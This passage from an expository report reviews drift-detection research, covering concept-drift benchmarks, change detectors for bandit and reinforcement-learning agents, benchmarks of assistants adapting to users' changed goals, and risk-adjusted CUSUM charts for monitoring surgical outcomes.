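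WATCH, which reweights old cases to allow for input drift, detected strong changes much faster than the two-part monitor. It detected STAGGER changes within 34 to 51 cases and identified input drift within 55 to 103. But it missed three of five SEA changes and took 821 and 5,506 cases to detect the other two. It also raised false alarms on two of five streams without a change at every threshold Oda tried. These figures come from Oda's re-implementation of WATCH, and his benchmark gives no credit for adapting to mild input drift, which is part of WATCH's purpose.

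When a change was barely large enough to count, repeated ordinary tests gave a diagnosis in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between a changed rule and no changed rule. A version of the monitor based on betting gave no diagnosis in such cases, but was slower to detect clear changes. Oda reports an extra delay of 20% in one comparison and a ratio of 1.8 to 2.6 in another.

He also tried the monitor on INSECTS, a set of real sensor recordings of flying insects in which temperature changed the signals at five known points. The monitor reported both input drift and a changed rule at all five. The task of naming the insect had stayed the same, so these were changes in the world, and an overseer would have been wrong to take any of the reported rule changes as a change in the objective.

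### Does the diagnosis improve the response?

Oda then compared policies for responding to alarms. Each retraining uses 2,000 recent labelled cases, and the percentages are the model's accuracy.

| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Input drift | Labels used on input drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
| Retrain once, at the known date of a changed rule | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.4% | 0 |
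| Retrain only if the monitor reports a changed rule | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |

The diagnosis saved labels but didn't improve accuracy, since unnecessary retraining did no harm here. Even the saving is uncertain, because the monitor needs a label for every case it compares, so an operator who runs it would already have most of the labels for retraining. On STAGGER, retraining after each alarm worked better than retraining once at the known date, because further alarms led to further retraining.

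The study is a weak basis for choosing a monitor. Its author designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and ran only ten seeds of each synthetic stream. The streams contain only abrupt changes, one type at a time. If the inputs and the rule both change strongly, the winning monitor is designed to report only the changed rule. Independent tests would be needed to show that its perfect score holds elsewhere.

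### Late and missing labels

The two-part monitor needs outcome labels to detect a changed rule, and Oda measured how much late labels delay detection. The monitor detected the change after 1,300 cases when labels arrived promptly, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late, so detection was delayed by as many cases as the labels were. Input drift took no longer to detect, and the monitor still raised no false alarms.

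*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In a stream of 100,000 cases, delaying the labels by 10,000 cases delayed the detections by about 10,000 cases. If an assistant's inputs and criterion change together, an alarm for input drift could therefore come well before any sign of the new criterion. In the meantime, an overseer might wrongly conclude that the criterion had not changed.

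Labels that never arrive, such as whether applicants a bank turned down would have repaid, can do more harm than late ones because waiting doesn't remove the bias. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) provisionally count each unlabelled case according to the model's own predicted probabilities. In tests on real data, this sometimes corrected the estimated recall (the share of positive cases the model finds) but only partly corrected other measures. The method would also be risky after a change of objective, because the model's probabilities would still reflect the old criterion.

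Prati and de Faria also address false alarms caused by label shift. Suppose a spam filter catches 60% of spam and lets through 95% of legitimate mail. If spam makes up 10% of messages, the filter's error rate is 4% + 4.5% = 8.5%. If spam grows to 30%, the error rate becomes 12% + 3.5% = 15.5%, although the filter is just as accurate on each kind of message. A monitor that tracks the 60% and the 95% separately would detect no change. In Prati and de Faria's tests, a detector of this kind raised no extra false alarms under label shift, while detectors based on the error rate did.

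### A model that changes the outcomes used to judge it

A model can also influence its own labels when people act on its predictions, which researchers call performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) simulates a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. A doctor who sees the prediction can schedule an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the readmission.

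Suppose the model flags 100 patients as likely to return without a follow-up. Half have a true risk of 80% and half 50%, so 65 would return if nobody received a follow-up. Doctors schedule one for 40 of the higher-risk patients and 10 of the lower-risk patients. Of the other 50, 8 + 20 = 28 return, or 56%. The model seems to have become less accurate, even though its predictions are as good as before.

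Giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual corrects this. Only one in five of the higher-risk patients went without a follow-up, so each of them counts 5 times, while four in five of the lower-risk patients went without one, so each of them counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of readmissions is 8 × 5 + 20 × 1.25 = 65 out of 100, the correct figure. But the method fails if doctors always give a follow-up to some type of patient, because there are then no patients of that type without one to weight. This is more likely when the model is accurate and doctors trust it.

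Feng and colleagues compared three criteria that a hospital could monitor. Average accuracy requires a minimum share of correct predictions both among patients the model flags and among those it doesn't. Subgroup accuracy applies the same requirement within chosen groups of patients. The overconfidence criterion requires that predicted risks are not too extreme for any group and does not need the weights.

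The simulations tested each criterion with two sources of data. In the observational data, doctors mostly follow the model, and the hospital has to estimate how likely each patient was to get a follow-up. In the randomised data, the hospital assigns follow-ups at random, with known probabilities that favour the model's advice less strongly. If a follow-up lowers a patient's predicted risk by 30 points, the patient has an 86% chance of getting one in the observational data and a 65% chance in the randomised data.

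Each simulation ran for 4,000 patients, with a shift at patient 500. The 12 settings varied the size of the shift (10 or 20 percentage points), the patients it affected, and whether it changed outcomes with or without a follow-up. Feng and colleagues set the alarm limits to keep the chance of any false alarm to 10% over the 4,000 patients. Their results are curves showing the share of runs with an alarm by each date, so they support a ranking but not a single average delay:

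| Monitor | Speed across the 12 settings | Effect of randomised data |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, unadjusted | Erratic: fastest if all patients' risks shifted, sometimes among the slowest otherwise | Not applicable |
| Average accuracy, weighted | Slower than overconfidence; sometimes ahead of subgroup accuracy | Faster or slower, depending on which treatment's outcomes shifted |
| Subgroup accuracy, weighted | Slower than overconfidence; sometimes ahead of average accuracy | Faster or slower, depending on which treatment's outcomes shifted |
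| Overconfidence | Consistently fastest of the three adjusted criteria | Little difference |

The unadjusted monitor was sometimes fastest because its measure of accuracy had already fallen before the simulated shift, when doctors started to act on the predictions. Randomised data sped up detection when the shift affected outcomes for patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when the shift affected outcomes for patients without one, because the observational data had more of those patients.

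The simulated shift favoured the overconfidence criterion. It lowered risks above 50% and raised risks below 50%, which made the model's predictions too extreme, the error this criterion is designed to detect. A shift that left predictions too close to 50% could produce a different ranking.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), a companion study, reports more exact false alarm rates for models that kept retraining on data whose distribution did not change. The target rate was 10%. For a logistic regression model, the rate was about 10% when the monitor measured shifts in risk and 16% when it measured them in log-odds. For boosted trees, whose predicted risks were less accurate, the rates were 19% and 24%.

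Retraining also delayed true alarms. After a large planted shift, the median alarm came 80 patients later if the model kept retraining. After a small shift, retraining often repaired the predictions before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm, and fewer than half of the runs raised one. Without an alarm, an overseer would not learn that anything had changed, though they might welcome the repair.

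Doctors' trust in the model made detection much slower when the shift was concentrated in high-risk patients. Doctors who trusted the model treated most of those patients, so few remained in the untreated group that the monitor used. When the shift was symmetric, trust made little difference.

### Larger benchmarks

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity prices, weather records and forest cover. They planted one change per stream and repeated each test 50 times. Their "label swap" most resembles a rewritten definition, because it gives every case of one class another class's label and leaves the inputs unchanged. A detection counted only if it came within a set number of cases of the change, or of its completion if the change was gradual. That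 limit ranged from 500 to 2,500 cases, depending on the dataset.

| Detector | Abrupt swaps detected | Gradual swaps detected | Share of alarms that were correct, gradual swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| DDM | 21% | 78% | 6% |
| Page–Hinkley | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| GMA | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

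SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with earlier ones, had the best balance of detections and false alarms. GMA, a moving-average chart, detected every swap only because it raised alarms so often. The results for input-only detectors agree with Oda's. ABCD(X) detected none of the label swaps, but it detected 96% of abrupt changes that shuffled the order of the input features.

Page–Hinkley missed 5% of changes in Oda's streams but 93% of abrupt label swaps in Cerqueira and colleagues' tests. Part of the reason may be that a label swap affects only one class and that these tests had a deadline. Page–Hinkley's F1 score, which combines the share of changes detected with the share of correct alarms, also varied with the classifier, ranging from 0 to 0.78 across five classifiers on the electricity data.

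The low shares of correct alarms are partly due to the simulation's design. In a stream of 100,000 cases, the change comes after 50,000 to 80,000. A detector with an average run length of 10,000 would have raised five to eight false alarms by then, so even if it detected the change immediately, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found that the choice of classifier mattered even more. On one stream with gradual changes, DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms with a simple naive Bayes classifier, and about 1,400 with a decision tree. DDM had the best overall score with naive Bayes, but the worst of three detectors with the tree.

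Across 10 detectors and 16 datasets, ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. The DDM result contradicts Oda's finding that DDM raises false alarms at any setting. SEED, which Cerqueira and colleagues found to be the most balanced detector, was also prone to false alarms in this comparison. Iovine and colleagues conclude that no detector is best on every measure. An operator should therefore test a detector with the model it will monitor before relying on a published ranking.

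Input-only detectors can raise many false alarms too. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data whose distribution never changed. The population stability index (PSI), which banks often use, compares the shares of old and new cases in ten ranges of each input. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on an average of 12 days with 150, and on none with 300.

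Sampling noise explains most of this. With ten ranges and 50 cases, chance produces an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18 for each input, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. Singh monitored 14 inputs. A D3-type classifier raised alarms on 3 of 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on almost none with 200 or more. Singh also recommends stricter thresholds to cut false alarms from the other tests, but his detailed counts are the same with and without them.

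### Planted changes and real ones

When a simulation changes a rule abruptly, every label follows the new rule immediately. If the change is gradual, labels follow the new rule with steadily rising probability. Real graders may keep using the old rubric for weeks, or apply a new one only to answers that remind them of it. These benchmarks therefore measure detection delay from when the labels begin to change, which in deployment can be long after the company changed the objective.

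Oda's perfect score for drift type covers only the distinction between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). To test whether a detector can tell a changed objective from a changed world, a benchmark would need something like an archive of old answers that graders judge again, and none of these benchmarks has one.

Planted changes are also simpler than real ones. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle each dataset first so that existing changes do not affect the results. Shuffling also removes seasonal patterns, busy days and other patterns in time that cause false alarms in practice. A real policy change often alters what customers ask as well as what counts as a good answer, and it may arrive in the same week as a new version of the model.

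The frequency of changes is artificial too. With 1,000 verdicts a day and an average run length of 20,000 verdicts between false alarms, a monitor raises about 18 false alarms a year. If the objective changes once a year, roughly one alarm in 19 is real, and if it changes every month, two in five are. A benchmark cannot show how often a particular company changes what it wants.

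## Experiments in which an agent's reward or goal changes

In most of these simulations, the detector does not affect the data it receives. But an agent that learns from reward sees the reward only for the actions it takes, so its choices limit which changes it can detect.

The simplest case is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round, the agent chooses one of several options and receives a reward that depends partly on chance. It learns nothing about the options it did not choose.

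### Why a settled agent misses an improvement

Suppose the customer-service assistant can offer an unhappy customer one of five remedies and receives a reward of 1 if the customer accepts. Customers accept a voucher 25% of the time and each of the other four, including free shipping, 10% of the time. A good learning algorithm soon offers the voucher in almost every case. Customers' preferences then change so that 30% would accept free shipping, while the voucher's rate stays at 25%. The assistant hardly ever offers free shipping, so the change is nearly dormant and leaves almost no evidence in the log. If the voucher had become less popular instead, almost every case would have provided evidence.

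Forced exploration can provide the missing evidence. If the assistant picks one of the five remedies at random in 5% of cases, each remedy is chosen this way in 1% of all cases. By the delay formula, detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 60 observations, so the assistant needs about 6,000 cases.

Exploration loses acceptances even when nothing changes. Four in five random picks are remedies that customers accept 15 percentage points less often than the voucher, so exploring in 5% of cases loses 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.006 acceptances per case, or 600 in 100,000 cases. Slow detection loses another 300, because in the 6,000 cases before the alarm the assistant offers a remedy whose acceptance rate is 5 points below that of the best one. The table compares several rates of exploration for one such change in 100,000 cases.

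| Cases explored | Delay, in cases | Lost to exploration | Lost to delay | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 120 | 1,500 | 1,620 |
| 3.5% | 8,600 | 420 | 430 | 850 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| 20% | 1,500 | 2,400 | 75 | 2,475 |

The best rate here is about 3.5%, but it depends on how often preferences change, which the company seldom knows. If preferences changed a quarter as often, the best rate would be half as high.

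### Attaching a detector to a learner

Researchers have combined bandit algorithms with change detectors. CUSUM-UCB, from 2018, runs a CUSUM on each option's rewards and discards that option's old results after an alarm. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a rule that picks the option whose reward could plausibly be the highest given the results so far. GLR-klUCB later replaced the CUSUM with a generalized likelihood ratio test, which doesn't require specifying the size of the change in advance.

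*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this design. Its method, DAL, adds a detector and a schedule of forced exploration to any bandit algorithm made for unchanging rewards. The agent tries each action on a short list once, lets the bandit algorithm choose for a long stretch, and then repeats the cycle. The detector keeps a separate reward history for each listed action. If it finds a change in the average reward for any of them, DAL erases everything the agent has learned and starts again.

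The list of probes can be much shorter than the list of actions. For example, if rewards depend linearly on ten features of an action, ten well-chosen probes are enough to reveal any change, even if the agent has 100 actions.

DAL has a guarantee on its regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action at the time. In most of the settings Gerogiannis and colleagues studied, regret over T rounds with N changes grows no faster than √(NT), apart from logarithmic factors. An agent that knew when the changes happened and restarted at each one would have regret of the same order. If the number of changes stays the same, a run 100 times as long loses about 10 times as much reward in total, or a tenth as much per round.

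This guarantee holds only if each change noticeably alters the average reward of at least one probe and if changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect data before and after each one.

### Detection compared with forgetting

An agent can also adapt without a detector by forgetting old data. Some methods use only a sliding window of recent results, some give older results less weight, and some restart on a fixed schedule. Forgetting makes the agent uncertain again about options it has not tried lately, so it tries them again. But it also discards useful data when nothing has changed, and it raises no alarm, so an overseer would not learn that, for example, customers now prefer free shipping.

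Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DAL with such methods on eleven simulated benchmarks of 50,000 rounds, each run 15 times. The rewards either drifted slowly or changed abruptly, on average about 9, 76 or 660 times. DAL had less regret than the forgetting methods, and its advantage was largest when changes were rare. It also had the lowest or close to the lowest regret on nine real datasets, including news clicks, share prices and COVID-19 treatment outcomes.

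Giving older data less weight can work better than detecting changes when rewards drift quickly. In a separate test, a method that does this was given the true amount of drift. It had 3.4 and 7.3 times DAL's regret in two settings with very slow drift. With faster drift, it had lower regret than DAL in two of the three settings, probably because the rewards changed further before DAL could reliably detect a change.

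The simulated benchmarks are easier than the free-shipping example. Most of the abrupt changes redrew the rewards of all the actions, so the agent's favourite action usually changed too. In tests with a finite list of actions, DAL also monitored the agent's ordinary choices, a step that the proof of its guarantee does not cover. In a 50,000-round test with ten probes, the published formula initially leaves about 165,000 rounds between cycles of probing. Most alarms in such tests therefore probably came from the agent's ordinary choices, not from forced exploration.

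Another experiment used only the probes for detection, so it gives a better idea of how long forced exploration takes to reveal a change. It compared probing actions in a fixed order with an adaptive rule that assigns spare probing slots to the actions whose rewards show the most evidence of a change.

| | 50,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes | 9.3 | 15.7 |
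| Detected, fixed order | 5.1 | 13.1 |
| Detected, adaptive order | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Delay in rounds, fixed order | 1,624 | 7,482 |
| Delay in rounds, adaptive order | 1,030 | 3,288 |
| Regret, fixed order | 3,055 | 20,989 |
| Regret, adaptive order | 3,083 | 18,320 |

In the shorter runs, the fixed order missed 45% of the changes. The delays count only the changes that the detector found, which took 1,624 rounds on average to detect when changes were about 5,700 rounds apart. The adaptive order shortened the delay in both cases but reduced regret only in the longer runs.

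### Tasks with several steps

In reinforcement learning more generally, an action also affects the situation the agent faces next. The agent may therefore earn less because either the rewards or the way the world responds to its actions has changed, so an overseer has to check both.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends the approach to tasks made up of repeated episodes, such as a robot's delivery runs. In most episodes, the agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode in which the agent acts at random, and uses the results only for detection. It keeps one set of histories for the reward of each action in each state and another for the state that follows. If DARLING detects a change in any history, the agent restarts learning at the end of the episode.

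The two sets of histories could help an overseer find out what changed, although DARLING responds to both kinds of change in the same way. If a warehouse begins to reward careful handling instead of speed, the reward histories should change and the others should not. The two kinds of change are harder to tell apart when the reward depends on where an action leads. If the robot's wheels start to slip, it will reach the loading bay less often, so the average reward for driving towards the bay will fall even though the warehouse values deliveries as before. A reward alarm is therefore better evidence of a changed objective if the other histories contain enough data to show a change but show none, though the sensor that records deliveries could still be at fault.

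Random probing can be very slow in a large task. Suppose a task has 20 equally likely states and four actions. A probing episode tries a given action in a given state at a given step with probability 1/80. If one episode in 20 is for probing, 60 observations of that combination take 60 × 80 × 20 = 96,000 episodes on average. A new objective that alters many rewards at once would usually show up sooner.

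DARLING's regret also grows as √(NT), apart from logarithmic factors, where T now counts episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. For tasks with a finite number of states, their guarantee for DARLING requires that random actions can reach every state at every step and that changes are far enough apart.

In tests on ten tasks, each with 50,000 episodes and up to 659 abrupt changes on average, DARLING earned more total reward than the forgetting methods every time, even though almost all the tests broke the conditions of the guarantee. This is good evidence that detecting changes and restarting helps an agent earn reward. It is weaker evidence that the alarms are accurate, because a false alarm reduces total reward only slightly if the agent relearns quickly, but an overseer would still have to investigate it.

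DARLING also outperformed MASTER, an earlier method that raises an alarm when the agent does worse than theory allows in an unchanging world. Gerogiannis and colleagues found an error in the proof that MASTER keeps regret low. They also calculate that, in a task with a finite number of states, MASTER would need at least 14 billion billion episodes before its detector could go off. A guarantee of low regret therefore does not ensure that a detector works over any realistic period.

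### What a reward change does to a learning agent

Wibowo and colleagues trained an agent to reach a target while avoiding ten obstacles in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells. In separate experiments, they changed each part of the agent's step after episode 250 of 400. In the reward experiment, the penalty for a move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target each fell from 10 to 1.

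The experiments tested three common learning methods. DQN estimates the value of each action from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the agent's policy using recent experience. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent reached the target, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Last 50 episodes before the change | 150 episodes after it | Lowest point after it | At the end |
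|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 96% | 75% | 46% | 68% |
| A2C | 81% | 63% | 53% | 61% |
| PPO | 73% | 68% | 50% | 62% |

All three methods did worse after the change than in runs without it. DQN's average success rate over those 150 episodes was about 25 points lower. None had returned to its earlier level by the end.

The timing of the decline is useful for detection. In the first episode after the reward change, DQN's success rate did not fall, because the agent had not yet learned from the new rewards and still headed for the target as before. When the researchers shifted the agent's view of the grid instead, the rate fell by 1.6 points in the first episode. This is close to the maximum of 2 points that one failure can cause, since each success rate is an average over 50 episodes.

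A monitor that tracks success would therefore react slowly to this change in rewards. One that tracks reward could react almost at once, because a successful run of 30 moves earned nearly 10 before the change and about −2 after it. But the overseer could not tell from total reward alone whether the scoring had changed or the agent had started to fail.

The experiments measured how well agents recovered, not how quickly anyone could detect the change. Results varied widely between runs, and the methods ranked differently depending on which part had changed. For example, DQN coped best with moving obstacles and PPO coped worst. An overseer therefore cannot tell what kind of change occurred from the size of the drop in performance without knowing how that agent responds to different changes.

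### Reward as a noisy signal

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tested detectors that use only the total reward of each episode. In the simulation, a "speaker" sees the colour of a target and sends a message to a "listener", which must move to the target. The two agents share a reward and learn to communicate through trial and error.

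Training lasted 40,000 episodes, and the change came halfway through. In one experiment, the reward changed so that the agents had to reach the landmark farthest from the original target. In the other, the landmarks changed colour, which made the agents' old messages unreliable, but the task was still to reach the target. Each experiment had three runs.

All the detectors used the same statistical test to compare recent values with earlier ones. They differed in whether they tested the raw rewards, a moving average over eight episodes, or how much that average fluctuated. The researchers call the last version PPR, short for "Patterns of Past Rewards".

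| Detector | Change | Delay, in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | Reward | 18,424 (two of three runs missed) | 0 |
| Moving average | Reward | 104 | 298 |
| PPR | Reward | 251 | 11 |
| Raw reward | Colours | 4,178 (two of three runs missed) | 0.3 |
| Moving average | Colours | 52 | 300 |
| PPR | Colours | 262 | 8 |

The moving average raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed, so alarms 52 and 104 episodes after the change are what one would expect by chance, even though they make it look fastest. PPR's results are more convincing because it raised an alarm only about every 1,900 episodes before the reward change. If its alarms came at random, the probability of three delays as short as PPR's would be about 1%.

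PPR still raised roughly ten false alarms for each real change, and its results depended heavily on its settings. In the colour experiment, giving more weight to earlier fluctuations cut the delay to 142 episodes but increased early alarms to 44. When PPR counted only the latest fluctuation, it detected nothing in any of the three runs.

Some of the early alarms may reflect real changes in reward, since the agents were still learning. They are false alarms only for an overseer who wants to know whether the task has changed. PPR also took about as long to detect new colours as to detect a new reward, and it raised the same alarm for both. DARLING's separate histories contain more information about the cause, but they require the agent to act at random for some episodes.

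### Assistants whose user announces a new goal

A language-model assistant can often detect a new goal from the conversation. A user who has been asking about a flight may write, "Actually, can we do something else first?" The assistant then has to identify the new goal and stop acting on the old one.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how an assistant responds when a customer's goal changes, using 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A second language model plays the customer and follows a list of goals, such as checking transactions and then disputing one. It moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful answer, or when the assistant asks whether there is anything else. The benchmark measures how many turns the assistant takes to acknowledge the new goal, first use a relevant tool, and complete the goal. If the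 customer changes goal at turn 10 and the assistant reaches these steps at turns 12, 13 and 15, the delays are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

An assistant "recovers" if it acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human. The table gives the detailed results for banking and for the newly written tasks in the other two areas.

| Model | Banking: recovered / transferred | Air travel: recovered / transferred | Retail: recovered / transferred |
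|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% / 21% | 92% / 8% | 88% / 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% / 40% | 79% / 20% | 92% / 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% / 42% | Not tested | 54% / 45% |

Rana and colleagues give Gemini's recovery rate for air travel as 48.6%, but this figure is unreliable because they state in their appendix that they lacked the credits to test Gemini's recovery on those tasks. They attribute the rate to late detection of the new goal. They also report that Claude recovered fastest. All three models are now outdated, so their rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

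The recovery rates are a poor measure of detection even for these models. In every row, recoveries and transfers together account for nearly all goal changes, so almost every failure involved a transfer. An assistant may transfer a customer because it misunderstood the new goal or because it understood the goal but could not carry it out. In one published example, the customer asks in the first message to unlock a card and then dispute a charge. GPT-4o unlocks the card and tries to file the dispute, but the tool returns an error, and the conversation ends in a transfer.

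An agent can also acknowledge a new goal but fail to act on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user gives a new starting point. In the failed attempt, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old address in the form and reports the wrong comparison.

InterruptBench has 165 web tasks in which the user adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement partway through. The user's message usually arrives once the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took in an uninterrupted run. The agent succeeds if it achieves the final goal, and the number of actions it takes after the message shows how long it took to adapt. Six models were tested, all now outdated. When users added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 50% of tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30.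 The other five models' success rates within 30 actions ranged from about 23% for Mistral Large 3 to 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. In cases where the user corrected a mistake, agents not shown the correction almost never succeeded, so the successes depended on using the new information. The failures are harder to interpret, because an agent might also have failed if it had known the final goal from the start.

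*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that emerged from a changing conversation with the same tasks stated in a single message. Across eight models, the share of fully correct solutions was significantly lower after the changing conversations. In a test of 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more requirements that the user had replaced or withdrawn. Keeping an explicit list of the current requirements raised the average score on another set of tasks from 0.367 to 0.467. Part of the assistants' difficulty was therefore in discarding the old goal, even when the user had stated the new one.

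### Changes the assistant must infer

A user may also change goal without saying so. For example, someone planning a trip may start to reject every expensive hotel after seeing the total cost. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers often announce the change, and that they did not test whether assistants can detect an unannounced one. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) criticises benchmarks that fix the timing and content of each change in advance. It introduces tests in which the assistant's reply can change what the user wants without the user saying so, similar to criteria drift among graders.

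An assistant that infers new goals too readily will also make mistakes. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested models on 2,400 series of conversations in which users' views on subjects such as health, politics and product preferences could change. Models that adapted strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift, while models that kept closely to the facts missed genuine changes of mind. Statistical monitors face the same conflict between false alarms and missed changes.

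A good test therefore also needs conversations in which the goal only appears to change. The banking example from Rana and colleagues happens to contain one. While waiting to be transferred about the disputed charge, the customer asks about wire transfer limits. An assistant that thought this question replaced the dispute would have dropped a request the customer still wanted handled.

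## Quality control in hospitals

Most of the evidence on detectors so far comes from simulations and benchmarks. Hospitals have monitored real outcomes for decades and face a version of the same problem. If more of a surgeon's patients die this year than last year, the patients may have been sicker, which is input drift. Or the surgeon's work may have become worse, which changes P(Y|X), the relation between a patient's condition and the outcome.

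### Charts that allow for the workload

Industrial managers worked on this problem before surgeons did. A regression control chart compares each measurement with the value a regression equation predicts for the conditions at the time, rather than with a fixed average. *A Regression Control Chart for Costs* (Mansfield and Wein, 1958) describes one that helped managers control the costs of a freight yard. *The Regression Control Chart* (Mandel, 1969) applies the idea to staff hours in workplaces where the workload varies.

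Suppose a depot normally needs 20 hours of work for every 1,000 parcels and handles 10,000 parcels a week. In a week with 12,000 parcels, staff work 240 hours. An ordinary chart with a reference mean of 200 hours might raise an alarm, but a regression chart would not, because it predicts 240. If staff took 240 hours over 10,000 parcels, the regression chart would show 40 hours more than expected for that workload.

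In surgery, the prediction is each patient's risk of dying, which doctors estimate before the operation. Statisticians call this risk adjustment.

### A score for each patient

Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, built risk adjustment into the CUSUM. They started from the Parsonnet score, which adds up points for risk factors such as age, diabetes and high blood pressure. From 2,218 heart operations in 1992 and 1993, they estimated how the score relates to p, the probability that a patient dies within 30 days:

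ln[p/(1 − p)] = −3.68 + 0.077 × score.

A patient with a score of 0 has a risk of 2.5%, and one with a score of 50 has a risk of 54%.

The chart is designed to detect a doubling of every patient's odds of death, p/(1 − p). It uses odds because doubling a probability of 54% would give an impossible 108%. Doubling the odds changes a risk of p to 2p/(1 + p), so 2.5% becomes 4.9% and 54% becomes 70%. The score for each outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the change to its probability before.

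For a death, the ratio is 2p/(1 + p) divided by p, so the score is

ln[2/(1 + p)].

For a survival, the probability falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)/(1 + p), so the score is

ln[1/(1 + p)] = −ln(1 + p).

The chart adds up these scores and never falls below zero. Six patients might affect it as follows:

| Patient | Parsonnet score | Predicted risk | Outcome | Score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | Survives | −0.02 | 0 |
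| 2 | 0 | 2.5% | Dies | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 50 | 54% | Survives | −0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 20 | 10.5% | Dies | +0.59 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 50 | 54% | Dies | +0.26 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 10 | 5.2% | Survives | −0.05 | 1.04 |

The death of a low-risk patient counts more toward an alarm than the death of a high-risk patient. With an alarm threshold of 4.5, seven deaths in a row among patients with a risk score of 0 would set off the alarm, but it would take 18 in a row among patients with a risk score of 50.

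Having sicker patients does not by itself push the chart upwards. If surgeons perform as expected, a patient's average score is p × ln 2 − ln(1 + p), which is negative for every risk p between 0 and 1. The average is −0.007 for a risk of 2.5% and −0.057 for a risk of 54%. If the odds of death have doubled, the averages become +0.009 and +0.054. The sickest patients therefore provide the most evidence in both cases.

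The CUSUM's floor at zero prevents a good record from hiding a later decline. A popular alternative, the variable life-adjusted display, plots the running total of expected minus observed deaths without a floor, so a surgeon's earlier good results can offset later deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the two in simulations with an expected death rate of 10% in which patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, the CUSUM was above its limit in all the runs, and the display was beyond its limit in 32%. They still suggest showing surgeons the display, which is easier to read, and running the CUSUM in the background to raise alarms.

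### Seven years of heart surgery

Steiner and colleagues tested the chart on 6,994 operations performed at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Of the patients, 461 died within 30 days of surgery. The researchers used the first two years of data to fit the risk model and the other five to test the monitoring. They used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of death, with a threshold of 4.5, and another to detect a halving, with a threshold of −4.

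Each chart has an estimated average run length of about 9,600 patients, or more than nine years at this centre. If the odds of death doubled, the first chart would raise an alarm after an average of 215 patients, compared with 485 for a CUSUM of observed minus expected deaths with the same run length.

The case mix differed greatly between surgeons. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, and a CUSUM without risk adjustment signaled around March 1995 that the trainees' results were unusually good. The adjusted chart gave no signal, because the trainees had been given easier cases. An unadjusted chart for one experienced surgeon signaled a rise in deaths just before the end of 1994. That signal also disappeared after adjustment, because this surgeon's patients were sicker. A hospital that relied on the unadjusted charts would have looked for explanations in the surgeons' performance, when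 the signals were due to case mix.

The experienced surgeon's result is less certain than the trainees'. Steiner and colleagues refitted the risk model to 1,000 resampled versions of the early data. In the most pessimistic 5% of the resulting charts, the experienced surgeon's line briefly crossed the upper limit in mid-1995, while the trainees' line stayed within its limits.

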